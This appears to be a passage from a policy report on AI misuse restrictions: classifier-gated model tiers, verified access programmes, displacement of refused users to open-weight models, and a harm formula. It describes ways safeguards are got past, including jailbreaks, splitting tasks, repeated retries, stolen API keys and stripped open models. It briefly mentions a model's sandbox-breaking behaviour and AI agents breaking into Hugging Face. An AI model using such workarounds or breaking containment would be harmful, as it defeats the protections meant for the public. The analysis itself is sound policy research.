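In the earlier formula, harm prevented = *R* × (1 − *s* × *h*), the internet is one of the substitutes. If it serves a novice as well as the model does, *h* is 1 and removing the capability prevents nothing. The laboratory trial's results are compatible with that. On the computer problems, *h* would be about a quarter if harm rose in proportion to accuracy, but it probably doesn't, because someone with a perfect plan still has to carry it out. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought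 that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, outbreaks caused by people would become about twice as likely. Removal is therefore partly a precaution against what later models will be able to do, and a developer has to take it before training, when it cannot yet measure the uplift.

### Models made from a cleaned model

Companies routinely adapt open models by training them on their own documents. If the original model lacks a dangerous skill, the adapted version will lack it too, unless the new documents teach it. *Deep Ignorance* supports this, since further training on Wikipedia text did not change the weapons biology scores of models trained on filtered data. Trained refusals are much less durable, because even harmless adaptation can accidentally weaken them.

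The same should hold for a rival that distils a cleaned model through its API, because a teacher model cannot pass on facts it does not have. But Anthropic found that student models can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges that barely mention them. Perhaps the student learns to reason better and so makes more use of what it already knew. If so, a cleaned teacher would pass on that benefit too. The student's training data may also include everything the teacher's developer left out.

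Inheritance also works against the developer. Once one skilled person gathers the dangerous text, uses it to restore the missing capability, and publishes the result, every model made from that copy has the capability, and people who could never have done the work themselves can download it.

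## Restricting who may use a model

Removing a dangerous skill from a model also takes it away from honest customers. A developer that wants vaccine laboratories and security teams to keep the skill has to decide who gets it and then stop everyone else from using those customers' access. The closest precedent in controlling the means of harm is the licensing of pesticide buyers, which reduced deaths less often than bans did.

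### Forms of restriction

All these restrictions require the developer to keep the weights private, because it loses control of a model once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

| Restriction | What the developer controls | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Nobody downloads the weights | Theft or distillation |
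| Identity check | Who holds the account | A stolen identity or a borrowed account |
| Purpose check | What work the customer does | A false description of the work |
| Filters for some customers | Which subjects the model will answer on | A jailbreak, or a task split into harmless-looking parts |
| Country ban | Where the customer is, or his nationality | A proxy or a foreign reseller |
| Staged release | Which organisations get the model first | Someone inside an approved organisation |
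| Internal use only | There are no customers | A bribed employee or theft |

A user's purpose is the hardest of these to check. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network asks a model the same questions as a criminal hacker would. Developers therefore verify customers' identities, ask for evidence of their work, and keep records so that they can trace misuse to individual customers.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

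In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to about 50 organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release that model to the general public, but hoped to offer models of its class widely once it had better safeguards. Anthropic did so on 9 June, selling one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

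The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and works in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. They differ in the classifiers that check each request. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Fable's classifiers block high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and most biology research. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for security and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

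This arrangement immediately offers a refused customer a weaker model from the same company, which can still see what he asks. If he accepts it, a criminologist would call the switch benign displacement. Nobody has published figures on how many refused customers accept the older model and how many go to a competitor.

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, somebody who stole the weights of Fable would have Mythos.

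The filters seem hard to beat. Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they use them at scale. The filters therefore work partly by raising the effort an attack takes and partly by raising the attacker's risk of being caught.

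Classifiers this strong also block honest customers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the block still reaches nothing dangerous. At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. As with the detector for distillers' accounts, most of the people they stopped were probably honest, because attempts at serious misuse are rare.

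Anthropic has since loosened its filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks falling by about 60 per cent in security and 40 per cent in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned security. Anthropic considers the new filters as robust as the old ones. This is the company's judgement of its own product, but it could be right if the classifiers now distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

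How much the filters limit a model's usefulness depends on the customer's work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 per cent on a general test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. A physicist would hardly notice the difference, but a virologist would find Fable blocked for much of the working day.

### Verified programmes

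Security teams can legitimately bypass the filters through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
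| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number. To get the middle tier, a small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs a year-old registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent piece of client work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

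Some of the programme's rules guard against people who never apply for access. Distillers have used keys taken from real customers, and the programme limits how useful such a key is. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow none. The higher tiers already allow none. This is benefit denial, like a radio that needs a code to work. For now, Anthropic also refuses to approve any product that would let a member's own customers query the model, which would make the member a licensed reseller.

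The checks are weaker in other places. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and a rejected applicant may try again after seven days, perhaps with better documents. A company that passes every check can later hire a dishonest employee.

Anthropic's larger business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks fixes. There, the company restricts what the model can be used for more than who can use it.

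OpenAI began its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The company then set out to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Members of the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI also gave that version to the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for testing.

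OpenAI verified large numbers of people early, while Anthropic began with about 50 selected organisations and added 150 more in June. Anthropic's October tiers, which admit individuals to the lowest level, bring it closer to OpenAI's approach. The number of members does not show which company is stricter. Judging that would require knowing how many applicants each company rejects and how many approved users later misuse their access.

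### The Mythos Preview episode

A staged release restricts access only as well as the least careful organisation on the list does. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Fortune (2026) adds that the group gained access partly because one of its members worked for an outside contractor.

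Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The group involved had not used the model for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), so the episode may have done no harm.

Still, it resembles the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model, where somebody with legitimate access let others in. The closed API has one advantage, which is that Anthropic can cut off an account or a vendor, whereas Meta could not get its weights back. However, Anthropic can only do so once it knows about the access, and these users apparently went on for a fortnight. A spy would have been quieter than these users, who were enthusiasts and talked to one another in a forum, which is probably how the story got out.

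The episode also matters for how far a programme can grow, because going from 50 organisations to 200 roughly quadruples the number of employers whose staff and contractors could do the same thing.

### Governments as gatekeepers

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known order of its kind under US export control powers.

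Country bans usually rely on rough indicators such as IP or billing addresses, and Chinese users have long bypassed these checks with proxies and resellers. Nationality is even harder to establish. Anthropic had no reliable way to check it in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, an attacker whom the order stopped could have got the same help from another model, so the order prevented no harm from that task. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government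 has not published its reasoning.

The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI decided to offer GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. The company confirmed the restriction on 26 June. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July two people had told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves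 private companies' releases.

The system is officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could still share a model with foreign governments. The events of June support Conner's reading, since a company that has seen a rival's product suddenly withdrawn on a Friday evening is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

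Critics object less to government control than to the way it works. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear procedures. A published threshold could be evaded, however. Tech Policy Press notes that if the rule counted computing power, a developer could keep a training run just below the limit and cheaply add abilities afterwards. That would also be a form of displacement, because the developer would change its methods to avoid the control.

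### Where banned and refused users go

The only direct evidence of what blocked users do next comes from the threat reports developers publish about customers they have caught. These reports include examples of every expected outcome.

Some banned users come back, and some plan from the start to be banned. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware writer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation that improved his program by one step, and then abandoned the account. Banning any one of those accounts would not have slowed him down. The same thing happened on a much larger scale during Alibaba's copying campaign, when traffic moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Others buy access from resellers, which is harder to spot because the developer sees only the reseller's account.

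OpenAI reported in October 2025 that several of the groups it had banned were also using other companies' models. They had started doing so before the ban, so this looks more like the parallel routes of weight theft and distillation than like displacement.

Some users leave after a refusal. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that a user had pasted a publicly available jailbreak into Gemini and asked for code for a denial-of-service attack. Gemini refused, and he left without trying again. He may have lost interest, like the burglars who took an obstacle for bad luck and went home, or he may have switched to a competitor's chatbot, as the customers of closed booter sites switched to other sites.

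Google cannot tell which of the two happened, and this is the main limit on all such evidence. A developer sees a banned customer again only if he returns to its service and it recognises him. If it bans 100 people and later links 30 of them to new accounts, the share who switched to something else, *s* in the earlier formula, could be anything from 30 to 100 per cent.

The reports also leave out everyone the developer failed to detect, and those people are likely to be the most skilled. The developer chooses which cases to publish, and it has reasons to prefer those that end with a successful ban or support the policies it wants. The reports rarely include the total number of accounts banned or what happened months later. They are therefore weak evidence about displacement, as a set of arrests that the police had chosen to announce would be.

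The UK institute's testers try to break safeguards, so they can judge how much effort an attacker needs to get past a filter. They do not observe customers, so they cannot report where people go after being refused.

### Who bears the cost

Restrictions most inconvenience people whose work resembles misuse. On the day Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate security work. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Independent researchers can now join the lowest access tier but not the two above it, so a freelance security tester must work for a company or use a weaker tool. In October, Anthropic warned that reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target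 because of demand.

These delays hurt defenders more than they hurt criminals who can use another model. Those criminals don't have to apply for access and need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all.

Access also varies between countries. The June expansion of Project Glasswing reached more than fifteen countries, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That probably left out most of the world's governments and utilities. Members abroad did not have secure access either, since American partners got Mythos 5 back first after the June order. Hospitals in countries that Washington distrusts run much the same software as American hospitals, and criminals can attack both.

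A few companies and, increasingly, one government choose who gets access. Axios calls the companies "kingmakers" because a security firm with the best model can find flaws that its competitors miss. One unnamed firm reported that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. A mistaken refusal can therefore decide which firms survive. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion", and its published rules let rejected applicants reapply but offer no independent appeal.

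Supporters reply that defenders need a head start, and that the gains reach people who never get access. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. When a software maker repairs one of them, everyone who installs the repair is safer. This is diffusion of benefits, much as a hidden tracker in one car protects the rest. Anthropic has also tried to spread the gains through a $35 million fund for open-source software and through security products that run Mythos on behalf of companies outside the programme.

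The reply is persuasive for widely used, maintained software. It is weaker for old hospital equipment and abandoned programs, because finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* notes that security teams already have a growing repair workload.

The head start is also short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the head start could end as early as December 2026.

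## Whether one developer's restrictions lower the total risk

Open-weight models caught up slightly sooner than Anthropic had forecast. In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, five months after Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models do about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks. Anyone can now download a model with hacking skills that Anthropic had kept for approved organisations. How much the restriction achieved depends on the harm it prevented in those five months and on what people who were refused access did instead.

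### Where blocked users can go

Someone refused by one developer can try another company's closed model, and safeguards vary between companies. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that xAI's Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, though xAI may have intended its filters to be narrow.

An offender can also download an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but outside testers have also had little trouble with open-weight models. AISI's *How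 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on some hacking tasks by asking again a few times.

Some misusers do not need a strong model. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and frauds in which the criminal poses as a company's boss. They sent each model a series of 12 requests covering every stage of a fraud, from planning to avoiding detection. Another AI model graded how usable each answer was, from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that runs almost by itself.

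Two of the 14 were open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. Some 22.5 per cent of their answers scored 4 or more, meaning that a criminal could use the material immediately, compared with 5.6 per cent for all 14 models. The most usable answers came from a retrained version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters. It averaged 3.26 on requests with a disguised purpose, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and far more capable model.

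Most answers gave little help, with 88.5 per cent scoring 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues tried only basic jailbreaks and relied on experts to judge what a web search would find, so the study does not show that the stripped models beat a search engine. For fraud, though, a weak model that complies seems more useful than a strong one that refuses. Someone writing scam messages therefore loses little when a frontier developer blocks him. Someone looking for unknown flaws in software needs a more capable model, so the gap between open and closed models matters more to him.

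### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the overall gap, based on an index that combines many tests. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

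The estimated gap is longer for hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and judged in December that it had broadly held. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, puts the gap at the upper end of that range.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, which probably inflates some open models' scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, when Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open models at four months.

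So 93 days is near the low end of the estimates. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private. None of these estimates is specific to weapons biology, where the gap could be quite different.

### The net effect

The formula for removing a means of harm, *R* × (1 − *s* × *h*), leaves out effects on people who never used the restricted model. Adding them gives

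*N* = *D*(1 − *s* × *h*) + *G*

*N* is the net effect of the restriction, and *D* is the harm it prevents at the protected model. *s* is the share of that harm that would have come from people who now go elsewhere, and *h* is the harm they do there relative to what they would have done at the protected model. *G* is the harm prevented elsewhere, for example because a rival copies the safeguard.

In a hypothetical example, a restriction prevents 60 units of harm at the protected model (*D* = 60). The people responsible for 40 per cent of that harm switch to another model (*s* = 0.4), where they do half as much damage (*h* = 0.5), and nothing else changes at other developers (*G* = 0). The restriction then reduces total harm by 60 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 48 units.

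The restriction backfires only if *N* is negative, which happens when *s* × *h* exceeds 1 + *G*/*D*. In the example, the people who switch would have to do more than 2.5 times as much harm as before. If the restriction also prevented 6 units elsewhere, that threshold would rise to 2.75 times.

As substitutes improve, *h* rises towards 1, and *s* rises too because fewer people give up when they can download an equally good model. When both reach 1, the first term is zero and *N* falls to *G*.

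A developer that tracks banned accounts can count the users who switch, but *s* is the share of harm that moves with them. Suppose ten blocked users would have done 60 units of harm, and one of them would have done 51. If only he switches, 10 per cent of the users have moved but *s* is 0.85. The most dangerous users are probably also the most persistent, so a low rate of switching among ordinary users is weak evidence about *s*.

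*G* can also be negative, because a restriction may take away a tool that network defenders would have used to stop attacks. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A rule that kept such models from everyone would have denied Hugging Face that help.

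### How losing sight of a user raises the harm

Because a downloaded copy is out of the developer's sight, a misuser who moves to one may do more harm with a worse tool.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a man plans 60 attempts at building an attack, and the developer has a 5 per cent chance of catching and banning him at each attempt. On average he gets about 19. If the developer's restriction sends him to an unmonitored model that is half as useful, he can make all 60. Provided harm is proportional to the number of attempts, *h* is 0.5 × 60 ÷ 19, or about 1.57. Assuming the restriction has no benefit elsewhere, it would increase total harm if people responsible for more than about 64 per cent of the harm switched models as he did.

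A lower price has a similar effect. AISI's July tests included a simulated attack on a company network. A long run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The largest open models limit this effect, because few individuals own the hardware to run trillions of parameters. Most people would have to rent it, and the rental company could monitor them if it chose to.

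Attackers use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. To count the attack as displacement, we would need to know whether the attackers had first tried a closed model and whether it refused them.

### What is known about each measure

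| Measure | Harm prevented at the model (*D*) | Share that moves (*s*) | Relative harm elsewhere (*h*) | Harm prevented elsewhere (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | Guess, based on expert scores | Guess, probably near 1 for states | Guess, though rankings of rival models give a hint | Guess |
| Capability removal | Partly measured, in trials of biology novices | Guess | Guess for biology | Guess |
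| Access restriction | Partly measured, in attempts to beat the filters | Lower limit only, from banned users who return | Partly measured, by the lag and price of open models in hacking | Partly measured, by flaws that approved users found |

Researchers have measured test scores, successful experiments and software flaws, but not harm itself. Estimating damage to victims from these measures requires a further guess.

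Weight protection has an advantage that the table does not show. A stolen copy is beyond the developer's control, so someone who gives up on stealing the weights and uses the API instead ends up on a monitored model rather than an unmonitored one, which lowers *h*. Access restriction can raise *h* by sending a monitored customer to a downloaded copy. This reasoning favours guarding the weights over strict vetting when a developer has to choose, at least for misuse that its monitoring would catch. It does not apply to a rival that uses the API to distil its own model.

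Removing a dangerous capability may lower total risk most when the developer of the best open-weight model does it, because users refused by closed models can switch to that model. If its developer filtered out weapons biology, those users would have no good substitute, and models built from the open one would mostly lack the knowledge too. A closed developer that removes the same knowledge protects only against misuse and theft of its own model.

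### What a delay is worth

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos pointless. That was premature, since AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open model for hacking, matched closed models from the previous November to February, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By late September, however, Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that open models with abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived.

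Restricting a model that others will soon match still prevents harm until they do. Suppose everyone the developer blocks switches to a substitute whose *h* rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over six months. The restriction then prevents a quarter of the harm over that period, or six weeks' worth. If developers restrict each new model in the same way, misusers stay a few months behind for as long as the gap lasts.

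AISI values the gap mainly as time for defenders to prepare, so its worth depends on how quickly they fix flaws. Until a published fix reaches users, it mainly helps attackers find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

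### Policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written the displacement argument into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions quoted by AI Lab Watch, OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

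Google DeepMind treats its measures as recommendations to the whole industry and says adopting them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's 2025 policy reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without them, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety criticised that decision in a November statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

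These companies expect *s* × *h* to approach 1 once a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, so that only *G* could justify the burden on honest customers. Some evidence from outside AI supports this expectation. OxyContin users switched to heroin, and booter customers found another booter within minutes. A determined hacker whom Anthropic refuses can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

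The reviews of crime prevention suggest that one developer's restrictions can lower the total risk, since the crime that moved to other places was usually less than the reduction at the protected place, and many offenders gave up. An angry teenager who asks the chatbot he already uses for help with an attack may never try another if it refuses. If the developer drops its safeguards because experts have an alternative, it also drops them for him. But switching is so easy online that the crime reviews probably overstate how many people would give up.

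Another problem with the clauses is that each developer's decision looks harmless on its own. If five companies offer equally good unguarded models, adding safeguards to one prevents almost no misuse, because its misusers can switch to the other four. Safeguards on the last unguarded model would prevent a great deal. A company that considers only its own contribution will therefore conclude at almost every stage that its safeguards make no difference. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's prevents it from becoming less protective than the weakest developer, but several companies could still settle for safeguards only slightly stronger than that developer's.

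OpenAI's test also requires a judgement about overall risk, which depends on *s* and *h*, and nobody has measured either. Under a more careful clause, a developer could keep safeguards that rarely bother honest customers, whatever its rivals do, and relax those that mostly block defenders once outside testers confirm that a rival's model gives the same help.

### Whether to adopt SL5 alone

The same reasoning appears in debates about security against theft. AI Lab Watch argues that only RAND's fifth security level (SL5) would assure safety, even for the models of 2025. It also argues that a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead. SL5 is expensive and slows research. If the careful company loses its lead as a result, the leading model will belong to a company with weaker safeguards, and *G* is negative.

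There is also a displacement argument, which is that a thief blocked by one developer can target another. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and a state has an independent 40 per cent chance of stealing each. It then has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one. If one developer makes its model impossible to steal, that chance falls only to 87 per cent. If all five cut their own risk to 10 per cent, it falls to 41 per cent. In this example, partial improvements by all five developers reduce the total risk more than perfect security at one.

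This depends on the models being equally good. If the developer that adopts SL5 is well ahead, a thief who settles for a rival's model gets something weaker, and *h* is lower. The case against acting alone is therefore weakest for the company in the lead, especially for its unreleased models. AI Lab Watch warns that if thieves can immediately take an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer cannot slow down for safety without risking being overtaken.

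The newsletter instead proposes that a careful company stay substantially more secure than its competitors and be ready to prove it. The company should also say publicly that security is poor because of haste, and try to agree with its competitors on improvements that no company would have to pay for alone.

The evidence from cars mostly supports developers adopting restrictions together. Steering locks on new British cars left thieves with plenty of older cars without them, while West Germany's rule covered every car within a year. But someone must develop a measure before a government can require it. A company that builds the tools for SL5 and shares them lowers the cost for everyone else, and this benefit is missing from the displacement argument.

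### How protection could spread between developers

Common standards are the most direct way to raise *G* because they remove rivals with weaker restrictions, but they are far from complete. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing new models does not cover open models, the most obvious alternative for a blocked user.

Developers may also copy one another's restrictions when no rule requires it. Axios reported that Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected security partners controlled access first. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe added protections that screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to reject malicious tasks. They also quote an observer who says Chinese practice on open-weight risk is becoming more sophisticated.

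At most part of this counts as diffusion. Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions and argued that small security teams should have such tools too. Anthropic then tested the safeguards and got past them most of the time. A two-week delay has some value, but it is much shorter than the several months that closed developers can provide.

Sharing threat information would help when misusers use several models. OpenAI has found banned groups doing so. If it shared their payment details and request patterns, other developers could close the groups' accounts before they moved their work. Mistaken bans would also spread, so an honest security tester misjudged by one company could lose access to every leading model at once. Sharing would not prevent misuse of model copies that people run themselves.

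Attackers' uncertainty about which targets were protected explained much of the diffusion in car theft and on the buses. A refusal creates no such uncertainty, since anyone can find out in a minute, at almost no risk, whether a chatbot will answer. Quiet monitoring works better, because if some developers report serious misuse to the police and nobody outside knows which, a misuser has to worry about all of them. Altering the answers given to suspected weapon makers could have the same effect, because they could not tell which companies' answers to trust. These are inferences from the crime studies. Both methods would also push cautious misusers towards downloaded models, where they have nothing to fear from a developer.

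### The dispute over cryptography

Sometimes a developer wants to restrict a discovery. According to Digg, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

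The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, also published in December, she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Criminologists would call this displacement by offender, since another laboratory can make the same discovery after the first stops.

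If open models follow public ones by three to eight months, outsiders could have the tools to repeat a finding within a year or so, though it may take longer if private models are further ahead. Replacing an encryption method throughout the world's software usually takes years. Keeping the finding secret for months would therefore cover only the start of that work, and the benefit depends on whether the work begins at once.

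Goldwasser's argument is stronger against pausing research than against restricting the findings. A pause gives up knowledge that defenders need to choose a sound replacement, which could make *G* negative. Restricting the details keeps that knowledge with a few people who can start the repair, but it excludes other cryptographers who might find a better repair.

### When one event matters more than the rate

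Thousands of cars are stolen each year, so researchers can compare the number of thefts before and after a new lock comes into use. The worst outcomes in AI, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of a dominant model, may happen once or never, which would leave too few cases for that comparison.

Suppose the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 1 per cent, and a restriction either halves it or does nothing. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the restriction works, because the chance of such a run is 90 per cent if it works and 82 per cent if it does not. Someone who began by giving the two possibilities equal odds should end up about 53 per cent confident that it works.

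The quantities in the formula also change meaning. With thousands of thieves, *s* = 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the harm moves, but with a single determined group it means a 40 per cent chance that the group tries another way. The net effect is then an average over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. A restriction could therefore be a good decision on average and still be followed by the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, because the group found another model.

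Fraud and ordinary hacking are common enough to count, so researchers could look for displacement in those crimes first. They would need to know which models the criminals used, but Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely include this information. Requiring police and companies to record the model used in each case would take little effort and would provide the missing data over time.

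For rarer harms, an experiment could measure *h* without a catastrophe. Researchers could give volunteers a difficult but harmless task, block half of them from the best model partway through, and record how much less they achieve with whatever they try next. Researchers would learn little about *s* from this, because volunteers have no reason to be as persistent as someone planning an attack.
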